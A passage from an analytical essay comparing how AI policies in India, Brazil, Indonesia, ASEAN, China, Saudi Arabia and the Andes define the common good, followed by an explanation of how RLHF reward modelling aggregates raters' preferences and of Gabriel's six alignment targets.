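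Data workers have a different complaint, because the AI industry already uses their labour. Ruttkamp-Bloem describes people in West Africa who label traffic images for self-driving car companies for almost no pay, in conditions she compares to sweatshops. They help build a technology they will never be able to use. Their interests also differ from those of their governments, which may hope to attract more of this work. The Blueprint's acknowledgements include Intel and Microsoft but no trade union. The African Union's list has no trade union either, though it includes Afripol, the body through which African police forces cooperate.

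Critics of governments are the least likely to be invited to help draft these frameworks. The UNESCO negotiations show how this affects a text. Most states wanted to keep a reference to protecting whistle-blowers, because some countries may treat them as a threat. Russia and Iran responded that their laws made no such distinction, so the provision would mean nothing there, but it stayed in. When a national drafting committee answers to a single minister, there are no foreign delegations to outvote the minister.

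### Rulers who speak for "the community"

These gaps matter more when a framework gives the community moral priority. A community cannot itself sign a procurement contract or instruct a software company, so someone has to say what it wants. The government has the officials and legal authority to do so, and it can claim that its opponents have put themselves outside the community. The community's priority, which philosophers meant as a limit on selfishness, then becomes a reason to obey the government. Suppose a ministry orders a chatbot to stop discussing a disputed election because the subject endangers social harmony. If a voter objects that she has a right to information, her claim does not depend on how many people agree with her. But if the community comes first, she must also show that she speaks for it better than the government does.

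Timmermann and colleagues warn about heads of state who equate data sovereignty with government control, and Matolino and Kwindingwi accuse political elites of using ubuntu to narrow debate. At UNESCO, Iran and Russia tried to delete a reference to the precedence of human rights from a paragraph on cultural diversity. Citing governments' responsibility for security and stability, Iran also wanted AI developers to inform states as well as people about decisions made by algorithms.

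Governments that prize individual liberty make similar claims in the name of national security or the majority, so the problem is not unique to communal ethics. A communal framework also need not serve the ruler. Wiredu's consensus, for example, would let a dissenting representative hold up a law. Whom a framework serves depends on whether it lets anyone other than the government say what the community wants. The African Union's strategy proposes consultation and an ethics board, but lets states decide whom they consult.

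## What do frameworks in Asia, Latin America and the Muslim world treat as the good?

Governments outside Africa also present their AI policies as serving everyone, and some put the word "all" in the title. India published a strategy in 2018 under the slogan "AI for All", and Brazil followed in 2024 with "AI for the good of all". The motto of the international AI summit that India hosted in February 2026 was a Sanskrit phrase for the welfare and happiness of all. Other governments appeal to a state philosophy, to social harmony or to Islam. It is hard to tell what these terms mean without asking who counts as a member, what counts as good, who decides, and what happens when one person's claim conflicts with the common good.

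### Welfare for all, in India

India's 2018 *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, written by the government's policy think tank, NITI Aayog, equates "AI for All" with technology leadership "for achieving the greater good". NITI Aayog's chief executive, Amitabh Kant, writes in the introduction that social goods should guide India's approach rather than "maximisation of topline growth". He argues on economic grounds that the state should act where the benefits of AI spill over to people who aren't paying. Farmers, for example, need AI tools, but a private company may not earn enough from them to justify the investment. The strategy concentrates on health, agriculture, education, cities and transport for similar reasons. This is close to the shared-conditions conception, although the executive summary lists economic growth first among the aims without ranking it against the others.

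NITI Aayog thanks Nvidia, Intel, IBM and McKinsey for their contributions, and gives particular thanks to the consultancy Accenture for helping to produce the report. The acknowledgements include no farmers' organisation, patients' group or trade union, though NITI Aayog called the text a discussion paper and wrote that wider consultation was needed. Abraham, Hickok and colleagues (2018), in *NITI Aayog Discussion Paper*, welcomed the text as a significant step but found it weak on privacy, fairness, accessibility and accountability. An individual's claims are most likely to conflict with the greater good in these areas.

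NITI Aayog wanted to promote jobs in data annotation, which means labelling examples for AI systems to learn from, because they could employ workers who had lost their jobs to automation. The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), an official summary, reports that by February 2026 India had a network of 570 laboratories in smaller cities training people in this work. Ruttkamp-Bloem compared the same kind of work in West Africa to a sweatshop. A ministry that measures only the number of jobs created will count the work as a success in both India and West Africa, whatever it pays.

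India's technology ministry released its AI governance guidelines on 5 November 2025. They rely partly on voluntary measures, according to AZB & Partners' *MeitY releases Guidelines on AI Governance* (2025). They also set out seven principles called *sutras*, a Sanskrit word for threads or aphorisms. The drafters based these on a committee report from the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, according to JSA's *India Artificial Intelligence Governance Guidelines* (2025), though the name suggests an origin in Indian philosophy. Six of the seven would be familiar to European policymakers: trust, people first, fairness and equity, accountability, understandable design, and safety with resilience and sustainability.

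The remaining sutra is "Innovation over Restraint". In its summary, the Press Information Bureau describes AI as a route to national goals such as development and global competitiveness, and says that those who govern AI should therefore encourage its adoption. The sutra reflects the aggregate conception of the good, since innovation should "maximise overall benefit while reducing potential harm", but it also gives innovation priority over caution when all other things are equal.

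Suppose a state government wants an AI system to find fraud among people who receive subsidised grain. The savings could help millions, but the system might cut off a widow whose name is spelled differently on two documents. The fairness sutra supports her, while the innovation sutra supports the government. The tie-breaker shouldn't apply, because other things are plainly not equal here, but a busy official may remember only the heading. The drafting committee recommends mandatory complaints procedures, and the official summary acknowledges that users often lack accessible and effective ones. Until those procedures exist, the widow's claim depends on laws Parliament wrote for other purposes.

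The motto of the AI Impact Summit (2026), *sarvajan hitaya, sarvajan sukhaya* ("for the welfare of all, for the happiness of all"), is philosophically more interesting than the guidelines because it changes "the many" (*bahujan*) to "all" (*sarvajan*) in an old Buddhist formula. In the original, the Buddha sends out his monks for the welfare and happiness of the many. The change rules out serving most people at the expense of a few, which the aggregate conception allows. Mohandas Gandhi likewise rejected the utilitarian "greatest good of the greatest number" in favor of the good of all, objecting that the utilitarian principle would let 51% of people sacrifice the interests of the other 49%.

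That difference does not affect the content of the summit's declaration, which does not mention rights, privacy or redress and uses the word "voluntary" ten times. Another Sanskrit phrase, translated as "the world is one family", introduces a passage on affordable access to AI resources, but the signatories only "take note of" a non-binding charter on the subject. The Indian information portal Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* says the declaration underscores that AI's benefits "must be equitably shared". The original wording is weaker, expressing a belief that AI's promise is best realised when humanity shares the benefits.

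The published list of endorsers has 87 countries, the European Union and a United Nations agricultural fund, and Vikaspedia gives a later total of 91. The list includes the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel. The text probably has so little substance that these governments could endorse it without sharing a conception of the common good.

### A plan and a bill in Brazil

In March 2024 President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva asked his science and technology council for an AI policy that was "genuinely Guarani", adding that it could be Yanomami as long as it was "an intelligence of our own" (Jornal da Chapada, 2024). The Guarani and the Yanomami are Indigenous peoples, but Lula seems to have used their names to mean "Brazilian", not to ask for an Indigenous ethic. The council evidently understood him that way. *IA para o Bem de Todos* (Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia,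 2024), the plan it presented that July, promises to respect the diversity of peoples and to train language models in Portuguese on national data, but it does not include any Guarani or Yanomami idea of how to live.

The plan's title, "AI for the good of all", echoes Brazil's 1988 constitution, which makes it a fundamental aim of the republic to promote the good of all without prejudice of origin, race, sex, colour or age. The plan defines its good more fully than most of the other texts do. According to the council, such AI is centred on people and respects dignity, social rights, cultural diversity and workers. It helps to overcome social, environmental and economic problems, and it rests on a right to development and on national sovereignty. It is also transparent, protects privacy, consumers and copyright, and supports fair international cooperation and democracy. Few Brazilians would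 object to any of these aims, so the difficult choices are made in the budget.

The council proposed spending R$23.03 billion between 2024 and 2028, with 60% for business innovation. Infrastructure, including one of the world's five most powerful supercomputers, would get a quarter, public services about 8%, and support for regulation and governance less than 0.5%. These figures exaggerate the tilt towards companies, because more than half of the total is credit that borrowers must repay. Regulation is also cheap compared with supercomputers. Even so, a citizen who read only the title would probably expect public services to get more.

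Some of the 31 projects for immediate action are easier to connect with the title. They include R$60 million for faster diagnosis in public hospitals, a chatbot to advise 1.5 million farmers, and software to check the quality of food bought for school meals. A camera that estimates the weight of cattle would also benefit the animals slightly by sparing them the stress of handling, though the council mentions better meat as another benefit.

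The council calls its process "highly participatory". It held six workshops with 300 participants and counted 117 institutions from government, business and civil society. This was a broader group than the one involved in India's strategy, but the participants mostly spoke for institutions. The final version appeared by June 2025 and kept the R$23 billion total, as LNCC's *Final Version* (2025) records.

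Brazil's AI bill, number 2338 of 2023, starts from the rights people have against those who build and use AI. The Senate's text (Brazil's National Congress, 2024) puts the "centrality of the human person" first among its 20 foundations. Anyone affected by an AI system would have rights to information, privacy and freedom from unlawful discrimination. If the system were high-risk, they could also demand an explanation, challenge the result and ask for human review. The bill would ban systems that use personality traits or past behaviour to assess someone's risk of committing a crime, even if a neighbourhood's residents felt safer with such a system and voted to have one.

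These rights belong to an affected "person or group", and people could defend them in court individually or collectively. South Africa's draft gave a village no obvious claim as a community over its recorded folk tales. Under Brazil's bill, a community with such a grievance could at least go to court as a group, and the bill includes cultural rights among its foundations. The senators used procedures for collective claims that already existed in Brazilian law, without drawing on ubuntu or any other communal philosophy.

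Under the bill, the common good is also a reason to relax the rules. Regulators could offer a simplified regime with more flexible obligations for "projects of public interest", including those that serve industrial policy or aim to solve Brazilian problems. A hospital chatbot for the Amazon or a welfare-fraud detector might qualify. How much the rights protect people would then depend on how regulators define the public interest.

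The AI bill in Brazil's Senate includes the protection of workers as a principle but has lost some of the provisions that would have helped enforce it. Its first principle repeats the OECD's word for word, "inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being", and adds the protection of work and workers. But in November 2024 the rapporteur removed provisions on mass layoffs and on workers' participation in impact assessments after requests from the national industry confederation, according to Data Privacy Brasil's *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*. The OECD describes the bill as drawing on international models, including the European Union's AI Act, while stressing Brazil's technological sovereignty.

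Brazil's AI bill is not yet law. The Senate (Senado Federal) was still registering amendments on 10 December 2024, the day it approved the bill unanimously. The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies, where civil society groups had to ask to see the draft report and for time to analyse it, as Transparência Brasil's *Open letter* shows. The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, had agreed to a vote on 27 May 2026, but in June he made it conditional on agreement with the Senate, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026). In August, TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026) reported that the vote still had no date because of political deadlock, disputed provisions and the election calendar. The bill was still in the Chamber on 5 November, according to *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*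 (Caldero, 2026), which examines its requirement that AI developers pay copyright holders.

Professional bodies have begun to address what these frameworks leave out. TozziniFreire reports that a resolution by Brazil's Federal Council of Medicine leaves the final decision on diagnosis and treatment to doctors and bars AI systems from communicating a diagnosis directly to a patient. Patients will therefore hear a diagnosis from a person. This rule does more to protect a human relationship than anything in India's sutras, although the council may have been mainly concerned with safety and doctors' authority.

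### Pancasila and the ASEAN guide

Indonesia's founders had to find principles that could unite hundreds of ethnic groups in a country with a Muslim majority. In June 1945 the nationalist leader Sukarno proposed Pancasila, "five principles", as the basis of the state. In their final form the principles are belief in one God, a just and civilised humanity, national unity, democracy guided by deliberation among representatives, and social justice for all Indonesians. The drafters removed a clause that would have obliged Muslims to follow Islamic law, partly to keep the Christian regions of the east in the new country. Pancasila is therefore a political compromise as well as a philosophy. Sukarno thought all five principles could be reduced to *gotong royong*, the help villagers give one another with tasks such as building a house.

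Pancasila's idea of the common good is partly relational, like Metz's, and its preference for deliberation (*musyawarah*) resembles Wiredu's preference for consensus. Unlike theirs, it makes religious belief part of the shared good. Pancasila does not favour one recognised religion, such as Islam, Christianity or Hinduism, over another, but its first principle does not cover atheists.

Indonesia's 2020 national AI strategy makes ethics a main area of work and ties it to the values of Pancasila. The communications ministry's December 2023 circular on AI ethics lists inclusivity, humanity, security, accessibility, transparency, credibility and accountability, protection of personal data, sustainable development and the environment, and intellectual property. "Humanity" matches the second principle of Pancasila, and inclusivity and accessibility could serve the fifth, social justice. Pancasila's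 principles of belief in God and deliberation (*musyawarah*) have no counterpart on the list. A company could satisfy every item without consulting a village about a system that decides who gets fertiliser subsidies. If officials took *musyawarah* as seriously as data protection, the company would have to consult the village first.

President Suharto, who ruled Indonesia until 1998, also used a shared philosophy against his opponents. His government taught an official version of Pancasila in compulsory courses and, from 1985, required every social organisation to adopt it as its sole ideological basis. Islamic groups and government critics who resisted looked like enemies of the nation. The five principles didn't require this, and many of Suharto's opponents also believed in them. But a commitment to unity and deliberation gives little protection when only the government may interpret it.

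Pancasila does not appear at the regional level. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), to which Indonesia belongs, issued its Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024. The guide offers companies seven voluntary principles: transparency and explainability, fairness and equity, security and safety, robustness and reliability, human-centricity, privacy and data governance, and accountability and integrity. Much of its practical advice, such as how closely a person should supervise an automated decision, follows an earlier framework from Singapore.

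In ASEAN's AI guide, the common good is mainly a market in which customers can trust AI products and companies can sell them across borders. ASEAN's membership explains much of this focus. Its members include democracies, an absolute monarchy and one-party communist states. Some are mostly Muslim and others mostly Buddhist or Catholic, and they normally decide by consensus. A guide that all of them can accept is unlikely to rest on one member's belief in God or another's belief in free elections. The guide's aim is modest, but a small business may find it more useful than a philosophical account of the good.

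### Harmony and security in China

Whether China belongs to the Global South is disputed, but its government presents itself as a voice for developing countries on AI. A committee under the science ministry issued Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence in September 2021. The norms begin with human well-being. Under them, developers should put the public interest first and promote harmony between people and machines. The norms also cover fairness, privacy, human control and responsibility, and refer to human rights. A set of principles from 2019 had listed harmony first.

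President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It calls for AI that serves people's well-being, for every country's equal right to develop AI, and for a larger voice for developing countries. It treats security as something states achieve through cooperation, not at one another's expense. The initiative also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' affairs.

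Most of these claims belong to states, and sovereignty mainly protects a government from outsiders. If a foreign chatbot told Chinese users about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, the Chinese government could object to this as interference, even though a historian might call it information. The African Commission's Resolution 473 also opposes domination, but it refers to peoples, and a people can have a claim against its own government.

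Critics argue that "harmony" in practice means obedience. Chinese internet users have made the same point for years by joking that a deleted post has been "harmonised". China's rules for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power or undermine national unity. They also forbid ethnic discrimination and violations of privacy, so their purpose is not only political. But China has no court or newspaper independent of the Communist Party that could back a critic's view of harmony against a censor's.

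China is also the clearest case here of a government turning its idea of the good into an alignment target. In a 2024 technical document, its cybersecurity standards committee tells companies to prepare at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse to answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of them. Companies also need a second set of at least 500 questions, on subjects such as China's political system, culture and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of these. A model that refuses all political questions would therefore fail. A government that wants its values to affect what a model says needs tests of some kind, and India's sutras and Brazil's plan contain nothing as exact as China's.

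Defenders can point to rules that help citizens against companies. Since March 2022 Chinese platforms have had to let users switch off personalised recommendations, and delivery companies that use algorithms to assign orders have had to protect their drivers' pay and rest. A courier in Chengdu may have a stronger claim against an algorithm than a courier in a country with more political freedom. These measures fit the shared-conditions conception well. Much of the dispute arises because defenders look at conflicts between citizens and companies, where appeals to the public interest have helped citizens, while critics look at conflicts between citizens and the state, where such appeals have mostly helped the state.

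The Confucian tradition itself offers a reason to object. In the *Analects*, Confucius distinguishes people who seek harmony from those who seek sameness. In an older story from the chronicle *Zuo Zhuan*, the minister Yan Ying explains the difference to his duke. He compares harmony to a soup in which a cook balances different ingredients, and says that a minister who agrees with everything his ruler says is like someone who seasons water with water. By that standard, a model that refuses to discuss the government's mistakes damages harmony. An appeal to Chinese values therefore does not settle the matter in the state's favour.

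### Maslaha and the Muslim world

Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority published seven AI ethics principles in 2023, the same number as India and ASEAN. They are fairness, privacy and security, humanity, social and environmental benefits, reliability and safety, transparency and explainability, and accountability and responsibility. The most distinctive is humanity, which is based on both human rights and cultural values. The principles include no rule for which should give way if the two conflict.

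In September 2024 the same authority and the Islamic World Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization, which has more than fifty member states, launched the Riyadh Charter on AI for the Islamic World. The charter presents Islamic values as a foundation for AI ethics. Neither the Quran nor the sayings of the Prophet mention AI, so anyone applying those values to it needs a method. Classical jurists developed several, and the most relevant is *maslaha*, usually translated as "public interest" or "welfare".

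The jurist and theologian al-Ghazali, who died in 1111, gave the best-known definition of maslaha. He defined it as what preserves the purposes of Islamic law, rather than whatever people want or think makes them better off. He named five purposes: religion, life, intellect, lineage and property. Some later jurists added honour, which would cover much of what people now call privacy. Jurists also rank interests by urgency, with necessities before needs and needs before refinements. This gives maslaha a rough order of priority, which the policy texts lack. For example, a system that keeps hospitals running would come before one that makes shopping easier, even if shoppers were willing to pay more.

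Al-Ghazali also considered when the public interest could justify sacrificing a person. In one example, an enemy army advances behind Muslim prisoners whom it uses as shields. If the defenders hold back, the army will overrun the country and kill everyone, including the prisoners. He allows the defenders to shoot only if the interest is a necessity, the danger is certain, and the threat is to the whole community. In another example, people in an overloaded boat could save themselves by throwing one passenger into the sea. He forbids this because it would save only the people in the boat, not the whole community. A utilitarian who counted only lives would find this hard to accept, because sacrificing one passenger would save the others.

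Al-Ghazali's conditions carry over to AI reasonably well. A health ministry that wanted to track everybody's phone during a deadly epidemic could argue that life was at stake for the whole community, but it would still have to show that the danger was real and the tracking necessary. A tourism ministry that wanted the same data to plan hotels could not make that argument. Al-Ghazali was writing about killing, so a jurist might reasonably accept a lower threshold for a loss of privacy. But his conditions are a better test of when a community's good may override a right than "innovation over restraint" or anything Gyekye offers.

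The difficulty is again who applies it. An old legal maxim holds that a ruler's treatment of his subjects is valid only if it serves their maslaha. In principle, this lets a scholar tell a king that he has acted unlawfully. But in Saudi Arabia the king appoints both the judges and the members of the highest council of religious scholars, so a scholar has reason not to challenge him. Jurists also disagree about how far maslaha extends. Most hold that it applies where scripture gives no rule, but al-Tufi, who died in 1316, argued that outside matters of worship it should override even a scriptural text. A Muslim government could justify very liberal rules for AI on his view, but would have much less room to do so on the majority's.

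Indonesia, Egypt, Senegal and Saudi Arabia all have large Muslim majorities, but their shared faith has not led to similar AI policies either. Indonesia's ethics circular contains no religious principle, and Egypt's 2023 charter follows the OECD.

### Buen vivir in the Andes

*Buen vivir*, or "living well", is the Spanish name for a family of Indigenous ideas from the Andes and neighbouring regions. Kichwa speakers in Ecuador call it *sumak kawsay*, and Aymara speakers in Bolivia *suma qamaña*. To live well is to keep good relations with one's community and with the land, rivers and other beings around it. It does not mean having more each year, and some of its advocates reject the word "development" because it implies that a community is always behind someone else. Of all the ideas in this comparison, *buen vivir* widens the community the most, because it treats nature as a member and not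 merely a resource.

Ecuador wrote sumak kawsay into its constitution in 2008 and gave nature legal rights that anyone may defend in court. Bolivia's constitution of 2009 lists suma qamaña among the ethical principles of the state, along with Guarani ideas of a harmonious life. Lula could have used these ideas from neighbouring Bolivia as a starting point if he had wanted an AI policy that was Guarani in more than name.

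The idea can have legal force. In 2021 Ecuador's Constitutional Court relied on the rights of nature to stop mining in the Los Cedros cloud forest. Governments can also praise the idea without following it. President Rafael Correa named his national development plans after buen vivir, but in 2013 he abandoned a scheme to leave the oil under Yasuní National Park in the ground, arguing that the country needed the money to fight poverty. In 2023 Ecuadorians voted to stop the drilling. Like ubuntu, buen vivir became a political doctrine only recently, and scholars disagree about how much of it is old.

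Buen vivir seems to have entered the discussion of AI mainly through scholars. Van Norren, for example, compared it with ubuntu and Bhutan's policy of gross national happiness before she turned to AI. Governments in the region have tended to use other terms. The title of Peru's 2023 AI law refers to promoting AI for the country's economic and social development, a goal that would fit equally well in a Ghanaian or Indian policy. The closest buen vivir has come to official use is indirect. According to Ruttkamp-Bloem, UNESCO's drafters took their idea of harmony between people and nature partly from Latin America, though they did not name buen vivir in the passage.

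Buen vivir would change some decisions if a government seriously adopted it. For example, a company might want to build a data centre in a dry Andean valley and cool it with river water. The African Union would weigh the jobs and computing capacity against the strain on local supplies, and try to reduce the harm. Under buen vivir, the river would have its own claim, which paying the farmers downstream would not satisfy. A critic could fairly ask who speaks for the river. Ecuador's constitution lets anyone do so, which at least means the government isn't the only one interpreting the river's interests.

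### Shared principles, different goods

Fairness, transparency, accountability, safety and privacy recur across these texts in slightly different words, probably for two reasons. People everywhere dislike being refused a loan by a machine when nobody can explain why, and governments copy existing principles. India, Brazil, Indonesia, China and Saudi Arabia all belong to the G20, which based its AI principles on the OECD's in 2019, and the opening words of Brazil's list of principles match the OECD's exactly. Either way, the shared list is weak evidence of any country's idea of the common good.

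These frameworks differ on what the good is, and sometimes conflict, so asking an AI company to respect "Global South values" doesn't specify what it should do. India's guidelines put national development first, while advocates of buen vivir doubt that development is the right aim. Brazil's senators gave people claims they could take to court, whereas under the Chinese norms, developers should put the public interest first and the party-state defines what that is. Pancasila and maslaha both include religion in the common good, but only Pancasila deliberately avoids choosing one religion.

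The governments agree on wanting independence, which includes their own computing power, data and models, and a larger say in the rules. NITI Aayog's successors use the term "strategic autonomy", Brazil's plan refers to technological autonomy, and the Chinese initiative refers to sovereignty, much as the African Union uses the phrase "Local First". This shared interest follows from a similar position in the world economy and is compatible with any of the ideas of the good below.

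| Framework | Who counts? | What counts as good? | Who decides? | What if a person's claim conflicts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India: strategy, guidelines and summit | Indians, with attention to marginalised groups; humanity in the summit's motto | Inclusive development and competitiveness | Ministries, with experts and companies | Existing laws apply; innovation wins when other things are equal |
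| Brazil: national plan | Brazilians, especially workers and diverse peoples | Well-being, development and sovereignty | The federal government, after workshops with institutions | The plan promises individual and collective rights and does not rank them |
| Brazil: bill 2338/2023 | Affected persons and groups | Rights, alongside growth and innovation | Congress, regulators and courts | People may challenge a decision alone or together; public-interest projects may get lighter rules |
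| Indonesia: Pancasila | The nation, as a community of believers | Unity, deliberation and social justice | The government, though the philosophy favours deliberation | The five principles give no order of priority |
| ASEAN guide | Users, companies and member states | Trustworthy products and a regional market | Member states by consensus; companies apply the guide | Companies assess the risk and choose how closely people supervise |
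| China: norms and global initiative | The people as a whole, and sovereign states | Well-being, harmony and collective security | The party-state | The public interest comes first |
| Saudi principles and Riyadh Charter, read through maslaha | Individuals and the community of Muslims | Religion, life, intellect, lineage and property | Rulers and jurists | Only a necessary, certain and general interest justifies the gravest sacrifices |
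| Buen vivir, mainly in constitutions and scholarship | People, their communities and nature | Balance among them | Communities in principle, governments and courts in practice | Nature may have rights too, and courts must weigh them |

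## How does training on individual preferences work, and is it Western?

Companies, not governments, train the AI systems that most people use. They start with a model that has learned to predict text, which makes it fluent but not reliably helpful. They then adjust the model according to people's judgements of its answers, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback. South Africa's draft policy recommended this method but did not specify whose feedback developers should collect.

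### From choosing an answer to training a model

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, describe three stages. First, the model learns to imitate good example answers. It then writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. In their example, the request is to suggest a drink, and the answers are coffee and tea. Developers collect many such choices from many people and use them to fit a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer people would prefer. It gives each answer a score, r, and assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

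P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If the scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of being chosen, and if A leads by two points, its chance is about 88%. Developers look for the scores that make people's actual choices as likely as possible.

In the last stage, developers train the original model to write answers that score highly. Training on the score alone could push the model towards strange text that the reward model overrates, so they subtract a penalty, with strength beta, for moving away from the original model's behaviour. The best solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/beta), where r is the answer's score, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. A smaller beta lets the model change more.

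### How a 30% minority nearly vanishes

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to pay her brother's school fees or put the money into her own savings. A hundred raters compare two answers. Seventy prefer A, which tells her to pay the fees, and thirty prefer B, which tells her to save. The scores that best fit this split are ln(7/3), or about 0.85, apart. A beta of 0.1 multiplies that gap by ten, to about 8.47. If the model was equally likely to give either answer before training, it should end up giving A about exp(8.47), or 4,800, times for every B. The arithmetic has no built-in bias towards individualism, and in this case it almost eliminates the advice to save, which thirty of the raters preferred.

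*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives the general rule that training raises the raters' odds to the power of 1/beta. It reports that developers usually set beta between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.01, the odds in favour of A would be a 37-digit number to one. Only a beta of 1 would preserve the 70/30 split.

The example assumes that the reward model matches the raters' split exactly and that training reaches the best solution. Developers often stop sooner. Xiao and colleagues think OpenAI has done so, and note that stopping early weakens the effect but doesn't change the training objective. Even if the model had originally favoured B by ten to one, it would still end up favouring A by about 480 to one. The most artificial assumption is that only two answers exist, since a real chatbot could also explain both choices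 and let the woman decide.

Amplifying the majority is often a good idea. If 30 of 100 raters get the capital of Kenya wrong, the model should not give their answer 30% of the time. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree in 37% of comparisons in one widely used dataset, and that researchers attribute much of this to random error. But the reward model receives the same 70/30 split whether 30 people misread the question or have a different view of what families owe one another. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the standard method treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth.

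### A vote without a discussion

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when there are more than two answers, a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks them as an election by Borda count would. An answer's Borda score is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the alternatives.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the best possible fit, each answer's predicted average chance of winning equals the share of comparisons it won, because otherwise changing its score would improve the fit. A higher score always means a higher predicted chance, so answers that won more often must have higher scores. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give every answer any score. Real reward models are trained on few comparisons and have to extrapolate to answers that nobody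 has rated, so the result describes what the method tends towards.

Suppose the chatbot can also give answer C, which tells the woman to split the money. Fifty-one raters rank the answers A, C, B, and the other forty-nine rank them C, B, A.

| Answer | Share preferring it to each alternative | Borda score |
|---|---|---|
| A: pay the fees | 51% over B, 51% over C | 51% |
| B: save | 49% over A, 0% over C | 24.5% |
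| C: split the money | 49% over A, 100% over B | 74.5% |

A majority prefers A to either alternative, yet C gets the highest Borda score. This looks like the kind of compromise Wiredu admired in Akan politics, but the Akan elders talked before deciding, while these raters never hear one another's reasons. Critics of the Borda count also say it rewards bland answers that few people love and few object to.

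A step that looks like data cleaning can also decide whether the majority or the compromise prevails. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers first take a majority vote on each pair of answers and discard the size of the majority. The reward model then ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win, which puts A first.

Neither rule implements the aggregate conception of the common good, because neither measures how much people gain or lose. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. Suppose eighty students each lose one unit from reading an irrelevant paragraph, and twenty each gain fifty because they can now afford college. The total rises by 920, but the students would vote against the paragraph 80 to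 20. The researchers also prove that no method using only comparisons between answers can always recover which answer does the most good on average. They also warn, fairly, that a system that gave more weight to the strongest feelings could serve fanatics.

### The morality inside the method

The procedure contains several moral assumptions. Raters work separately, each judgement concerns one answer, every judgement counts equally, and nobody deliberates. A communitarian could accept some of these. Equal weighting, for example, gives a widow as much influence as a chief, which a village council might not. But only the people a company hires have this influence. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* makes this point, describing the result of pooling labels from unrepresentative contractors as an implicit voting rule, not society's preferences.

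Judging one answer at a time is a more serious limitation. If a chatbot tells one farmer to switch from maize to onions, the advice may be excellent. If it gives the same advice to fifty thousand farmers in the same district, the price of onions will collapse. Every rater could be right to prefer the onion answer, and the farmers would still be worse off as a group. Raters also don't deliberate with each other, which matters because people often change their minds when they learn how a decision would affect someone else.

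Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue against treating preferences as the goal of alignment, a view they call "preferentism". Its four claims are that people act, roughly, to satisfy their preferences, that rational agents maximise expected utility, that an AI system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and that a system serving many people should satisfy their combined preferences. They object that people form their preferences from values and reasons, revise them over time, and take many of them from the people around them. A parent's concern for a child, for example, isn't a taste the parent would have had alone.

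They also argue that developers misdescribe their method. Companies ask raters which answer is more helpful, truthful or harmless, and seldom what they would personally like. A rater can recognise a helpful answer to a question that doesn't interest her. A company could equally ask which answer would do more for trust between neighbours, without changing the formula for the reward model. The individualism therefore comes more from the questions companies ask, and from having raters answer them alone, than from the mathematics.

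Research papers often skip this distinction. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, while 91% did not specify whose values they meant. The 82% figure partly reflects how the papers were chosen, since each cites at least one of four influential works, most of which are about training on human feedback. The review also found that most of the papers treat values as individual rather than collective. This finding is the most relevant to communal ethics but also the least reliable, because the researchers agreed on how to classify papers on that question only slightly more often than chance would predict.

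### Six things an assistant could aim at

Preferences are only one possible alignment target. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six such targets. An AI's target affects how it responds if the woman asks it to write a message telling her brother that she won't pay his fees.

| Target | What the assistant would do |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Write the refusal exactly as she asked for it |
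| Expressed intentions | Refuse without starting a quarrel, if that is what she meant |
| Revealed preferences | Help her to pay, because she has paid after every earlier refusal |
| Informed preferences | Help her do what she would choose if she knew he could get a bursary |
| Interest or well-being | Help her do what is best for her, counting both her savings and her family ties |
| Values | Help her do what she morally ought to do, as she or her society defines it |

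The first five refer only to the user, partly because Gabriel concentrates on cases with one person and one AI system. Her brother counts under these five only if she cares about him or gains from the relationship, but he can have a claim of his own under the sixth.

Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, prefers the sixth option, moral principles, because they can combine respect for a user's wishes with limits that protect others. He is especially critical of revealed preferences because people choose things that harm them, want to control how others live, and learn to expect little when they have always had little. For example, a girl who has never met a woman with a degree may not ask for help applying to university. His examples of values that AI could follow include an ethic of mutual recognition and collective bonds, which he connects with ubuntu and feminist ethics of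 care.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should meet the standards of its role, such as a good assistant or medical adviser, rather than those of morality as a whole. Everyone with a stake in the role should negotiate these standards. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations rather than their flaws, objects that negotiators may hold unacceptable values, which the process could then endorse. It proposes a minimum standard that no negotiation can remove. Defenders of gay Ghanaians or Ugandans would have good reason to want such a standard, but someone would still have to decide what it includes.

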